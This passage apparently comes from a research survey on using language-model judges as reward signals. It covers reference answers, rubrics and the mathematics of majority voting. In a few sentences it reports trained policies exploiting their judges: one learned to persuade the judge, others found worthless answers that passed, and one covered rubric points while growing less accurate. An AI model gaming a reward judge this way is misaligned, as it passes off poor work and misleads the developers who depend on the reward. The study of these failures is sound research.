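A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers agree, rather than work out for itself whether an answer is right. The judge in the earlier example could solve two thirds of the problems and, without references, accepted only 67% of the right answers. With references, it could accept nearly all of them without becoming any better at mathematics.

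Sometimes a program can do the comparison too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge only extracts the policy's final result, such as 2/3, and a program checks whether it equals the target, which might be written as 4/6.

This helps explain why small judges did so well in Laddha and colleagues' test, which gave them the reference answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measures the effect of a reference on more open-ended tasks. Across 11 open judges, average accuracy was 72.3% without a reference and 79.1% with one, and the smaller judges gained more. Two other prompts that included a reference reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, so most of the improvement depended on how the prompt told the judge to use the reference.

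Giving the judge a reference answer also improves the policy trained on its ratings. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's unaided ratings scored 23.9% on a held-out part of HealthBench, while one trained on its ratings when it also saw a reference answer scored 31.7%.

A small judge still has trouble with partly correct answers. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people and models graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and the models saw the reference answer. On a lenient count that treats correct and incomplete answers alike, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with people 84.4% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83.9%. On a strict count, the figures were 54.2% and 68.7%. A developer who only needs to reject wrong answers could therefore use the smaller judge, but one who wants to reward completeness might not be able to.

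References introduce their own errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, while judges that rely on references alone mark down correct answers that the references omit. A judge must also follow the reference when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) investigates failures to do so. A reference also doesn't make a judge safe to train against. Lyu and colleagues' judges compared every answer with the correct one, yet policies still found worthless answers that the judges accepted.

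### What repeated votes add

Suppose a judge picks the better answer with probability 0.6, and its verdict varies randomly each time. If the trainer asks five times and takes the majority, the result is right when at least three verdicts are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

With 25 votes, the majority vote's accuracy would be 0.85. This calculation assumes that the votes are independent and that every pair is equally hard. If both were true, almost any judge that beats chance could become a good one with enough votes. The table compares three judges that are each right 60% of the time on a single vote.

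| Judge | 1 vote | 5 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.6 on every pair | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Always right on 60% of pairs, always wrong on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Right with probability 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.3 on the rest | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Voting only removes the variation between a judge's answers to the same question. As votes are added, accuracy approaches the share of pairs on which the judge is right more than half the time. If a systematic bias makes the judge usually wrong on half the pairs, voting makes those wrong verdicts more consistent and can lower overall accuracy.

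Even independent votes may not be the best use of the judge. By the earlier formula, using five votes per pair to raise accuracy from 0.60 to 0.68 cuts the labels needed from 25 times as many as with a perfect judge to about 7.5 times. But each label then takes five queries, so the total is about 37.5 times as many queries as a perfect judge would need. Labeling more pairs once each takes fewer queries and is the better choice unless new prompts or answers are expensive. If the judge doesn't reason first and the trainer can read its token probabilities, one query gives the share of votes each answer would get over a very large number of votes.

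The reported gains are closer to the table's second row than to its first. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five samples of reasoning improved accuracy only a little. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores for each checklist item, then repeated the training with 3, 5 and 10. The number of scores made little difference on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 scores, mainly on content and situation constraints, which are harder to judge. Grading took 92 hours with 25 scores and 40 hours with five. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for writing and refining rubrics, uses only three verdicts per criterion.

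Voting also does not keep a policy from exploiting the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the policy still learned to persuade it.

Votes from different models can help more if the models make different mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) keeps the rubric fixed and uses several judges together as the reward, with their disagreement as part of the training signal. It finds that the choice of judge affects the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, such as rejecting a correct answer because the reference omits it.

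### Whether the ability has only moved elsewhere

One objection is that these aids only shift the requirement to whoever writes the rubric or reference. Much of the evidence supports this. Gunjal and colleagues used o3-mini and GPT-4o to write rubrics from reference answers, and Xie and colleagues' probe depended on GPT-4o's verdicts. Mu and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and revised the prompts by hand until the judge's verdicts matched their own labels.

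Moving work from the judge to whoever writes the reference or rubric can still be worthwhile, because the writing is done only once per prompt, while the judge must grade every answer. In Gunjal and colleagues' work, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the same rubric was used for all of them. A developer can have an expert or a large model write the rubric and use a cheap model for the grading.

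The objection also fails to explain all of the gain. In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote the checklists and judged the answers. It did see sample answers of varying quality when it wrote them, but no stronger model contributed. Gunjal and colleagues also tried weaker rubric writers, and the policies' scores on the held-out HealthBench questions were:

| What the judge received | Policy's score |
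|---|---|
| No rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Rubric by Qwen 7B, no reference | 31.9% |
| Rubric by GPT-4o, no reference | 34.2% |
| Rubric by o3-mini, written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter model without a reference answer produced two thirds of the improvement on HealthBench that the best rubrics did. HealthBench also grades answers against a list of criteria, so it may favour policies trained with any kind of rubric.

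However, a model can't always identify which of its own rubrics are good. In *C2* (2026), a judge based on Qwen3 was right on 61.0% of pairs without a rubric and 62.4% with one of its own rubrics chosen at random. When GPT-5 sorted the model's rubrics by quality, the judge's accuracy was 74.7% with the good ones and 49.3% with the poor ones. GPT-5 was told which answer in each pair was better, so a developer couldn't select rubrics this well in practice. The experiment still shows that the model could write rubrics that helped it, and that a bad rubric can lower a judge's accuracy to about chance.

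A rubric can't replace all of the judge's own assessment, because a policy can develop faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy using GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, and compared it with the model it started from. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but frontier models judging without it preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A more capable judge using the same rubric would have given much the same rewards, since most of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts on those points were already right.
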